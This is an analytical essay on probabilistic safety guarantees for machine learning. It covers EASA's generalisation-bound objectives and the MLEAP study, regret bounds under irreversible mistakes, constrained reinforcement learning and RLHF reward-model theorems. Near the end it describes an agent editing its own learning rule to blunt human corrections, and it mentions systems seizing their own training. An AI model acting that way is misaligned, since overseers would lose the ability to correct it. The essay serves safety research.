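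*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using generalisation bounds to calculate how likely a learned component is to cause a hazard. The developer trains a classifier, estimates its error by experiment and computes a generalisation bound, then retrains with more data if the bound is too high. Engineers include the error probability, with the bound, in the hazard calculation and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate. A learned component could therefore have a better safety case than traditional software, for which developers usually calculate no probabilities.

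Kaindl and Kramer called this a vision paper and were open about its weak points. The additional data should include rare and difficult cases, but deliberately adding these changes the distribution of the training data, and the bound assumes that training and operation share one distribution. They described their procedure as a heuristic use of statistics and conceded that the best bound they knew of "still differs by magnitudes" from the measured error. Yet they concluded that once the theory was available and engineers had adopted it, the safety risks of ML-based systems "will be precisely known". Even a very tight bound could not make those risks precisely known, because it covers only average error on a fixed distribution.

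In the meantime they suggested a more modest use for the bounds, choosing between candidate networks, since a bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. The evidence for this was mixed. Kaindl and Kramer cite a large experiment by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in which many norm-based bounds failed to predict which networks would generalise well. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did better.

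At about the same time, EASA published two joint reports, in 2020 and 2021, with Daedalean, a Swiss company whose camera-based landing guidance served as the example. The reports helped to develop what EASA calls learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to systems that learn from data. The first report drew on statistical learning theory with the aim of guaranteeing performance on unseen data, but found that bounds for large networks were usually too high. It also described a tool for detecting data from outside the expected distribution. The second recommended that when engineers convert a trained network to run on aircraft hardware, they treat the converted network as a separate model and repeat every check. A bound proved for the original network need not hold for the converted one.

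### Objectives LM-04 and LM-14

Objective LM-04 in the Concept Paper reads, in full, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA explains that the bound should be probabilistic, with the gap less than ε with probability greater than 1 − δ over possible training sets. It gives the VC formula as an example and mentions that compressing a network can improve the bound. Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should then verify the anticipated bounds using the test data.

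Directly below the formula, EASA concedes that the known bounds for neural networks and other large models are often too high to help, unless the developer has "an unreasonable amount of training data". It leaves open that sharper bounds may arrive. Until then, it allows applicants to use bounds obtained during testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large additional test set. A developer with a large network can therefore use a guarantee from test data to meet an objective that comes from the theory of training data.

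The guidance also uses the bound in the safety assessment. The applicant chooses an error measure that reflects the hazard, adds the bound on the generalisation gap to the error seen in development, and uses the sum to estimate how often the component will fail in operation. For instance, if a runway detector misses 1 percent of runways in its training images and the gap is at most 2 percentage points, the applicant would assume that it misses 3 percent in operation. If the bound is too high, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the design of the surrounding system.

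This is close to Kaindl and Kramer's proposal, and EASA attaches a similar reservation. It warns that the errors are averages and that the assessment has to take this into account. A detector that misses 1 percent of runways overall might miss half of them in low sun. EASA adds in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. Even a margin of one percentage point is very large for aviation, where a failure that could destroy a large aircraft has to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

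### What EASA's contractors found

EASA said in the Concept Paper that it expected to refine its advice on both objectives using the results of a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Three contractors carried out the project over two years with EU funding: Airbus Protect, a subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national laboratory for measurement and testing; and Numalis, a software company. They selected 13 bounds from the literature and tried to apply them.

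The contractors began with a simple task, sorting small pictures of clothing into ten kinds, with 60,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. They built six networks with between about 570,000 and 22 million parameters. The bounds limit the gap in cross-entropy loss, which rises as a network gives less probability to the correct answer. A network that gives all ten kinds the same probability has a loss of 2.3, and the contractors wanted a gap of at most 0.4. The gaps measured with the test pictures met this target. The bounds ranged from 1.8 to over 62,000 before training and from 1.2 to 147 afterwards, so none was low enough to guarantee a gap of 0.4 or less.

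Some of the lower figures are also less reliable than they look. The figure of 1.8 comes from a theorem that assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. EASA's contractors state this condition when they introduce the theorem but still apply the theorem to all six networks.

They then redesigned a network to lower its bounds, removing layers and filters to cut its parameters from about 8.3 million to 425,000. One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Together with a training loss of about 0.2, this guaranteed with 95 percent confidence that the loss on new pictures would be below 1. At a loss of 1, a network typically gives the correct answer a probability of 37 percent, so it can still give a wrong answer a higher probability. Although the guarantee improved, the network's measured loss rose from 0.23 to 0.29.

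Giving up some performance for a simpler model with a guarantee can be reasonable for a safety engineer, since EASA notes elsewhere that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain. It is not reasonable when the guarantee is too weak to rely on and the loss of performance is real. The bounds also did poorly at choosing between networks, the more modest use that Kaindl and Kramer had suggested. Among the fully connected networks, the bounds favoured the smallest, with five layers, but tuning on held-out data favoured one with 11.

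The contractors next examined three aviation systems. The first transcribes what air traffic controllers say to pilots, and the second finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The third, ACAS Xu, gives drones instructions for avoiding collisions. Four of the 13 bounds were practical to compute for these systems. Several others required training records that the contractors did not have. For the first two systems, the contractors also had to treat complicated networks as fully connected.

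| System | Parameters | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Damage detection (dents) | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

EASA's contractors called the bounds for transcription and damage detection vacuous. They estimated that a tight bound would require more than a billion training examples. The damage detector's original dataset had 3,659 training photographs of dents and 28 of lightning strikes.

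Ordinary testing was much more informative than the bounds. The damage detector did poorly on its test photographs, and the speech models missed their target of at most one wrong word in ten. Airbus's speech model, trained only on recordings from French airports, performed worse on a wider range of accents. A tight bound would not have revealed the problem with accents, because it would have described performance on more recordings from French airports.

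### The network with a tight bound

The collision avoidance network is the one clear success. It is tiny by current standards and was trained on a huge amount of data, and its bounds after training are small. The contractors concluded that its average prediction error over the whole domain is at most a few percent.

The network estimates a cost for each possible command, such as turning left or right, and the drone follows the one with the lowest cost. Safety therefore depends on which command ranks lowest, but the theorem limits only the error in the costs. The contractors point out that two commands can differ in cost by as little as 1 percent, and say that an error of 0.2 percent could change the choice. (Simple arithmetic suggests 0.5 percent, since two costs 1 percent apart can swap places only if their errors add up to 1 percent.) On either figure, an average error of a few percent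 is too high to guarantee the right command.

The system is also an unusual test of generalisation. ACAS Xu already exists as a set of tables that give a score for each command in each situation, and the network is trained to reproduce them. EASA's contractors say the aim here is to monitor how well the network learns the tables, more than to guarantee its performance on unseen data. Because the tables are finite, a developer can check the network against every entry, so the bound was least needed in the case where it worked best, although a drone will also meet situations between the entries.

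*MLEAP*, a report by EASA's contractors, says in its executive summary that "moderately sized networks" can have precise bounds and that the results for deep networks are "inconclusive". Both descriptions are more favourable than the findings in the full report. The only aviation network with a tight bound has 13,000 parameters, and the full report calls such networks "relatively small". The results for deep networks are fairly conclusive for these bounds, networks and datasets, because a limit of 15 on a gap that should be well below 1 provides no assurance.

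### A bound that is easy to verify

The study also exposed a weakness in the objectives. Under LM-14, the applicant checks on test data that the gap stays within the bound. A looser bound makes this check easier to pass, and almost any network will pass with a bound of 147. EASA's contractors report that their bounds satisfy LM-14 but give no confidence that performance on the training and test data is similar.

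LM-04 has the same weakness, because it specifies a "quantifiable" bound but not how small the bound has to be. A loose bound becomes a problem for the applicant only through the link to the safety assessment. An applicant who had to add 147 to the expected loss would have to look for a better bound or a different design. That link is therefore the most important part of the scheme, but EASA offers it as one possible approach.

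As an alternative for large networks, EASA recommended a bound from held-out data. The contractors examined a theorem by Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose work EASA had cited for this purpose, and called it vacuous. The theorem's bound depends on the number of candidate networks, and the contractors counted every network that could satisfy certain settings, which gave them infinitely many. But the theorem only requires the set of candidates to be independent of the held-out data, so a developer who finishes training one network before looking at those data has only one candidate. With 10,000 held-out examples, the gap between the error on those examples and the true error rate is then at most about 1.2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. For a million candidates fixed in advance, the limit is about 3 points.

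The contractors' own report supports this more favourable reading. In an earlier passage they give a standard formula for a network evaluated on a separate test set, and this formula also doesn't depend on the size of the network. For 99 percent confidence, it requires about 265 million test examples if the tolerance is 0.01 percentage points, but about 26,000 if the tolerance is one percentage point. The first number is so large because the tolerance is very small, as it was for self-driving cars. The study's negative result therefore applies mainly to bounds from training data, and a regulator could ask for bounds from test data without waiting for new mathematics.

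### The evidence around the bound

EASA did not intend the bound to be sufficient evidence of safety by itself. For now it accepts no learned components at the two highest levels of design assurance, which cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes systems that keep learning in service, so that the network in the aircraft is the one the developer tested.

Other objectives deal with the assumptions behind the bound. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that their data represent them. They must also plan for inputs outside those conditions, for example by monitoring for them, and decide which data to record in service to detect distribution shift. Where the remaining risk is too high, EASA suggests monitoring the component's output and switching to a traditional backup system when something goes wrong. For designs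 with redundant components, it advises applicants to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. Mobileye has not published evidence of this for its sensing subsystems.

The contractors take a similar view of the bound and recommend supplementing it with statistical tests, simulations of different conditions, conformal prediction and a close analysis of the remaining errors. They also observe that a network with good average performance can still do badly in particular regions, such as near the boundary between two classes.

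A critic can fairly object that EASA wrote generalisation bounds into its guidance before they worked at the scale applicants needed. Developers may spend months computing numbers that no safety engineer can use, or shrink a good network to improve a bound that remains too weak. The objective also calls for a mathematical limit on how often the finished learning system will be wrong, which aviation regulators have never asked for with ordinary software.

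EASA's defenders have the stronger case, though. The agency stated the weakness next to the objective, offered an alternative, and excluded the most critical functions. It then commissioned a test of its own idea and published the results, which were mostly unfavourable. It also has good reason to ask more of learned components, because engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a written requirement but cannot do the same for a network's weights. They therefore need other evidence about untested inputs. The fault lies mainly in the wording of LM-04, which an applicant can satisfy with an uninformative number.

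The wording of guidance on generalisation bounds matters more as the guidance turns into rules. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for comment. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are meant to support the use of AI in the aviation domains identified in Article 108 of the Act, within a framework that could later extend to others. If a specification required only a quantifiable bound, applicants could comply with a vacuous one. A strict ceiling on bounds computed from training data would exclude both of the larger networks in the MLEAP study, however well they did in tests. Letting applicants also meet the ceiling with held-out data would avoid both problems, but they would need more test data to claim greater safety.

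## Regret bounds and mistakes that cannot be undone

Regret bounds are for systems that keep learning in use, unlike the networks covered by EASA's guidance, which stop learning before they are used in flight. The bounds are good evidence of safety when each mistake is small and the system can learn from it, but the usual proofs do not apply when one mistake can end the run.

### How a learner earns its bound

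In symbols, with ℓₜ(a) for the loss from choosing option a in round t and aₜ for the option the learner chose, regret after T rounds is:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a)

Regret grows faster with the number of options when the learner sees only the result of the one it chose. A weather forecaster can check the next day how every rival forecast would have done. In such problems, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of options, as the post *online guarantees and ai control* explains. A doctor who prescribes one drug does not find out what another would have done. A learner in that position has to try each option, so its regret typically grows in proportion to the number of options. With 1,000 options, the two rates differ by a factor of more than 100.

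Theorists call the doctor's problem a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines, and call each option an arm. A standard algorithm for it assumes that every arm gives rewards between 0 and 1 with a fixed average. In each round, the algorithm scores every arm by adding a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the arm's average reward so far, where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm it has never pulled has an infinite bonus, so it starts by pulling every arm once.

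The proof also relies on the bonus. An arm's true average is very unlikely to differ from the observed one by more than the bonus, so the learner can prefer an arm that is worse by Δ only while that arm's bonus is at least Δ/2. This allows about 8 ln T/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret on average, so the arm adds at most about 8 ln T/Δ in total. For Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 11,000 bad pulls and a regret of 1,100, or about 0.001 per round.

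### One fatal arm

Suppose a controller chooses one of three valve settings for a boiler each day. Setting A gives 80 percent of the maximum output and B gives 90 percent. C bursts the boiler, and output is zero from then on. The controller starts without this information, so it tries A on the first day, B on the second and C on the third. If one unit is a day's maximum output, the controller produces 1.7 units over 1,000 days, while using B every day would have produced 900.

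The boiler burst doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that one bad pull loses at most 1 and that every round starts afresh, so later pulls can make up for the loss. The burst violates the second assumption. If the owner could replace the boiler overnight but each burst killed a worker, the second assumption would hold, and the problem would be the assumed limit on losses. When one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the standard algorithm pulls the bad arm about 28 times in a million rounds, which is an excellent result by the usual measure.

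A more careful algorithm would not help without further information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can only guess which is which because nothing distinguishes them in advance.

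Some definitions of regret leave out most of the loss from the burst, because they compare the learner only with the best option in the situations it met. After the third day every setting produces nothing, so the controller's regret stops growing. Its total is 1.0, with 0.1 from the first day and 0.9 from the third. Measured against a controller that kept its boiler intact, the regret is 898. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful under the more lenient kind of definition.

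### Christiano's low-stakes condition

AI safety researchers first used regret bounds to address distribution shift, since many of these bounds hold without the i.i.d. assumption. For this reason, *Online guarantees and AI control* prefers them to guarantees for a fixed distribution, which it calls "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario".

A learner can satisfy such a guarantee and still go wrong on exactly the decisions that matter, as long as its total regret stays within the bound. The same post suggests comparing the learner with a stronger benchmark, such as a person who may consult the learner but relies on their own judgement for important decisions. The post calls this remedy unsatisfying.

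Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, dealt with the problem by stating the condition under which the timing of errors would not matter. Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher, and "aligned" here describes a system that acts as its users would want. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. Formally, ρ is the most that one decision can change expected utility, assuming the system is aligned from then on. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is a total utility within

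O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would achieve over T decisions.

The argument starts from a history in which every decision is aligned, then replaces each decision in turn with the one the system actually made. Each replacement adds at most ρ to the total shortfall. This total is the regret of an online learner, so a regret bound limits it. Gradient descent has such a bound if the loss is convex and the aligned system used for comparison is fixed.

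Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. He expects a similar bound to hold in practice, because whatever stops training from finding the best model should limit aligned and unaligned models alike, but says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise. For the systems people worry about, the formula is therefore a conjecture based on a proof for the convex case. It also assumes that utility is measured correctly, which a learned reward model may not do.

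Two examples show the effect of the condition. Both take the hidden constant as 1. In the first, an online shop uses a system to choose which product each visitor sees. A bad choice costs at most $5, and the system learns from each result within ten visitors. Over a million visitors, the formula limits the loss to 5 × 10 × 1,000, or $50,000, which is 1 percent of the worst possible loss of $5 million. With four times as many visitors, the limit only doubles.

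Suppose a system runs a chemical plant where the worst decision costs $1 billion, and it learns from each decision before making the next. Over a million decisions, the regret bound is $1 trillion, so the plant could have 1,000 of the worst accidents without exceeding it. The problem is worse for a system that could take control of its own training, because it would not be retrained afterward. Christiano excludes that case by requiring that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process quickly.

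Total losses can never exceed ρT, so the formula is informative only if the delay k is less than √T. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and retrains every night would have to run for 10,000 days, or 27 years, before the formula became informative. This is partly a weakness of the formula. For convex losses, there are bounds for delayed feedback that grow like √(kT), and under these the limit would fall to a tenth of the maximum loss after 100 days.

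Christiano uses the theorem carefully. He proposes solving the low-stakes case first and leaving catastrophes for separate work, and he doesn't claim that deployed systems meet the low-stakes condition. He also warns that a low-stakes world can still go badly wrong if things get worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. The condition has since appeared in a formal safety argument, the UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case.

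### What "safe" means in constrained reinforcement learning

Another line of research separates safety from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an agent acts in a series of episodes, and each action brings a reward and a cost. The agent tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget. The theorems bound both the total regret in reward and the total amount by which costs exceed the budget. Researchers often call a method safe when the second total grows no faster than √T.

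Whether that is reassuring depends on how they add up the violations. Suppose the budget is 1 per episode, and the costs alternate between 0 and 2. If episodes under budget can cancel those over it, the total violation is zero. Without cancellation, it is half the number of episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) criticises cancellation for "obscuring prolonged unsafe behavior" and gives a method whose total violation, without cancellation, stays nearly constant over time. In exchange, the method's regret grows like T^(5/6) over T episodes. For a million episodes that is 100,000, where √T would be 1,000.

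Even without cancellation, the word "safe" can cover many violations. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, call their method Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration. In the abstract they describe it as "an efficient algorithm that learns candidate safe subgraphs", meaning maps of the actions that may be safe. Their theorem limits the total violation over K episodes to the order of

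H√(SAK) + S²AH²

with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this is about 103,000, leaving aside constants and logarithms. A single step can add at most 1, and the agent takes 10 million steps, so the violation is at most about 1 percent of the maximum. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the second term alone is four billion, more than the agent could possibly incur in its first 200 million episodes.

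Zuo and colleagues are open about this. They state the bound in the abstract and write in the paper that they "allow violations during exploration". They also prove a bound that grows much more slowly when unsafe actions exceed the threshold by a clear margin. The method's name is more likely to mislead a reader than their description of it.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses stronger wording. Its abstract describes a setting of "strict feasibility, where no violation is allowed", and its introduction speaks of "preventing catastrophic outcomes while maintaining safety throughout the learning process". But the theorem guarantees zero violation only for the policy that the algorithm returns after learning. Learning takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps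 per episode, ε the tolerance, and ζ how far below the safety limit the safest policy can stay. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, that is 3.2 trillion episodes. For the learning period, Liu and colleagues define violation so that episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. Such a theorem could be useful for a robot trained in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, but the introduction is about accidents in the real world.

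By contrast, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) uses "safe" in its ordinary sense when it reports "the first safe algorithm that achieves regret of" order √T in its setting. The system must, with high probability, stay inside a safe region while it learns, and the √T bound applies only to the reward it gives up. The result covers a system with a single variable and linear dynamics, roughly like the temperature of one tank.

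Theorems that guarantee no violations need prior knowledge. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which claims "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, assumes that the constraints change slowly, that some option always satisfies them by a margin, and that the learner knows a safe starting point. According to the paper, nobody could guarantee safety without that starting point, because even the first choice might be unsafe. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) proves that, with high probability, every action in every episode is safe. Zuo and colleagues observe that guarantees of this kind rely on known safe actions or policies.

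An agent can also run dangerous experiments with zero violation if the constraint is on expected cost. Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, where 1 stands for a fatal accident. If the agent knows a policy with zero cost, it can run a completely unknown policy with probability 0.01 in each episode and always stay within budget. Over 10,000 episodes it would run about 100 such trials, all of which could be fatal. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) identifies the two assumptions that allow this kind of exploration: a limit on the violation at each step and a safe policy with a known margin.

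Some theorems exclude part of the agent's experience from the violations or costs they bound. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose subtitle includes "Zero Constraint Violation", has a theorem that permits violations during an initial estimation phase and none afterwards. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), the method makes 2H + 1 runs per round for episodes of H steps, or 41 runs when H is 20. The theorem's total excludes the costs of the auxiliary runs used for exploration. The paper states this exclusion next to the bound, but a citation of the bound alone would omit it.

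*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its guarantees "do not imply per-episode safety during learning". Cumulative violation is a sensible measure for wear on a machine or congestion in a network, where harm accumulates and the system can survive a bad day. It is a poor measure for collisions, yet many papers in this field give autonomous driving as their first example.

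### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bounds regret in terms of the agent's probability of surviving the whole run, rather than its average loss. The agent tries to maximise this probability, which is the product of its payoffs in each round. Each payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A 1 percent chance of disaster per round gives an average loss of only 0.01, but an agent that runs this risk 10,000 times has practically no chance of surviving. To survive 10,000 rounds with 99 percent probability, it needs an average risk of about one in a million per round.

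The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, if the agent asks in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who never fails. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent is guessing in at least 90 percent of the sections. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

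The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have either a finite VC dimension, with inputs that are not too concentrated, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a related measure for inputs chosen by an opponent. The second assumption, "local generalization", is that when the agent takes the action the mentor would recommend for a similar input, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

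The algorithm assigns a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever the input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, while asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake.

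With n-dimensional inputs, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives both for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Limit on added risk of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, reducing the added risk to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. The theorem proves that an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often, but it doesn't give developers a number they could use in a safety case. Regret is also measured against the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have no regret and still cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues say that people should perhaps not build high-stakes applications for which no nearly safe mentor exists. They also show that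 some assumption like local generalization is necessary, since without one the agent might have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible even for learnable classes.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore also considers ordinary reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and the agent is never reset. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so the full loss from an irreversible mistake counts. Under similar assumptions, both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks the mentor grow more slowly than the number of time steps, T. The theorem allows infinitely many states, whereas earlier results by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy covered only finite sets, in which an agent can eventually ask about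 every state.

The regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which in one dimension is about 32,000 over a million steps. An agent that falls into a trap near the start could lose up to a million in reward, so if the mentor avoids such traps, the agent's chance of falling into one is at most about 3 percent. A disaster near the end adds little to the regret because few rewards remain to lose. In ten dimensions, the bound allows the agent to lose about half of all possible reward.

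### Learning without a mentor

Assigning a human supervisor to every deployed system may be impractical, so Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

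Two impossibility results limit what regret bounds can guarantee when mistakes cannot be undone. First, if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, as algorithms that begin by pulling every arm do, can have infinite expected regret. Second, if every input is extremely unfamiliar, no agent, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because it cannot find out whether acting is beneficial without risking a ruinous loss.

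Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar inputs, and stops acting in any region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its regret is of the order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where P is the probability of an input that far away. In one dimension, with a million rounds and constants set to 1, the first term is about 1.9 million. An agent that never acts has a regret of at most one million. The guarantee becomes better than the one for doing nothing only after about 25 million rounds.

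Liaw and Plaut list most of the gaps themselves. The algorithm must be given in advance how quickly rewards can change, how noisy they are and how long the run will last. It can also make mistakes that are bad but not ruinous for a run of that length. Any given loss, including a death, stops counting as ruinous if the run is long enough, even though a longer run doesn't make a death more acceptable. The assumption that abstaining is safe also excludes many of the cases that motivate the work, such as a surgical robot, which cannot safely stop halfway through an operation.

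### Agents that edit their own learning

All these theorems assume that the learning rule stays in place. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that regret bounds no longer constrain an agent once it can edit that rule. The agent might give less weight to human corrections, or drop the hypotheses that a correction would favour. Updates would continue, but they would no longer change how the agent behaves in new cases. An agent needn't be hostile to make such edits, since they will look like improvements if corrections tend to lower its score.

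The evidence for this is thin so far. In a small synthetic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. Accuracy hardly changed (0.917 and 0.915), but the improvement from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The reported spread on each figure is more than 0.003, much larger than the difference between them. The second classifier also only trained for longer and did not edit itself. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy illustration and do not present it as a test of advanced systems.

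They consider the reply that a system remains correctable as long as it keeps receiving updates, and answer that running an update does not guarantee that the correction takes effect. This is right, but the theorems still hold, because they do not cover a system that rewrites its learning rule. A developer can keep the guarantee by putting the rule where the agent cannot change it, which is the same outside protection that Wang and colleagues want for their checks on self-edits. An agent also cannot reduce its true regret by ignoring corrections. An outside record of its losses would show the regret growing, provided that people can recognise the losses and the agent cannot alter the record.

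## Accurate reward models and the behaviour they produce

A regret bound assumes that somebody can measure the losses. Nobody has a formula for how bad a chatbot's answer is, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate one from people's choices between answers. Theorems establish how many choices are needed for an accurate estimate. But developers then train the chatbot to give the answers that the estimate rates highest, and those may be the ones it rates inaccurately.

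### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the first step, people see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, to these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a true reward r and that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

People choose between equally good answers at random. They pick the answer with the higher reward about 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when they differ by 5.

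In the second step, the developer trains the chatbot's policy, meaning its probability of giving each possible answer, to score highly on the reward model. Most developers subtract a penalty from this score when the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the chatbot as it was before this step. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure that also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this penalty the most popular choice as of 2026.

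A typical theorem comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. With n comparisons, their policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

C · K · √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

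C is a constant, and this version leaves out a small correction. The factor γ depends on how widely rewards vary. 1/γ² is about 26 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 23,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. It is larger for the wider range because people then pick the better answer nearly every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. With 1,000 features, rewards between −1 and 1, and C and K set to 1, keeping the shortfall to at most 0.1 takes 2.6 million comparisons.

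K measures coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the answers that the best policy would give. If those answers depend on a feature that varies in only one comparison in 10,000, K is about 100. The number of comparisons required grows with K², so the developer needs about 10,000 times as many as if K were 1.

The theorem also requires a pessimistic policy, which is chosen to maximise the lowest reward consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that simply maximising the fitted reward can fail. They construct a problem with only four actions in which this method falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has.

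### What the abstracts promise

Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "validate the empirical success" of the algorithms in InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. They also state there that the results assume a linear reward and require coverage. But the guarantee is for the pessimistic method, which they say may not be directly implementable for neural networks. InstructGPT instead used a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They offer their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, which is much weaker than a guarantee for InstructGPT.

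Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, go further and promise "high-confidence safety guarantees". Their method trains a second network, the cost model, on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. It then tests the finished chatbot on reserved prompts and rejects it unless an upper confidence limit on its average cost is below a threshold. Under their theorem, the method returns an "unsafe" chatbot with probability at most δ.

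"Unsafe" here means that the average score from the cost model exceeds the threshold. A chatbot that gives 99 answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 100 has an average of about −4, so it passes at a threshold of 0. The threshold is also poorly defined, because the method fits the cost model only to comparisons, which depend on differences in cost. Subtracting 10 from every cost would fit the data equally well and could make a failing chatbot pass. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, had extra terms that pushed the costs of harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out.

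In their experiment with δ = 0.1, none of 30 runs returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, 30 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 10 percent, which is just enough to support the limit set by δ. However, the test of safety was again the cost model's average. GPT-4, a more independent judge, compared answers to 100 prompts and rated the new method's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is modest evidence of an improvement. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes unchanging prompts and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless describes the aim as a guarantee that "harmful responses remain below a target threshold", which sounds like a limit on the number of harmful answers.

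"Alignment" can be just as narrow a term. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) calls a class of rewards "alignment learnable" if some finite number of independent preference examples is enough to improve on a reference policy. It proves that a class has this property if and only if a certain dimension of the class is finite. It does not establish the smallest number of examples needed, which it leaves to later work.

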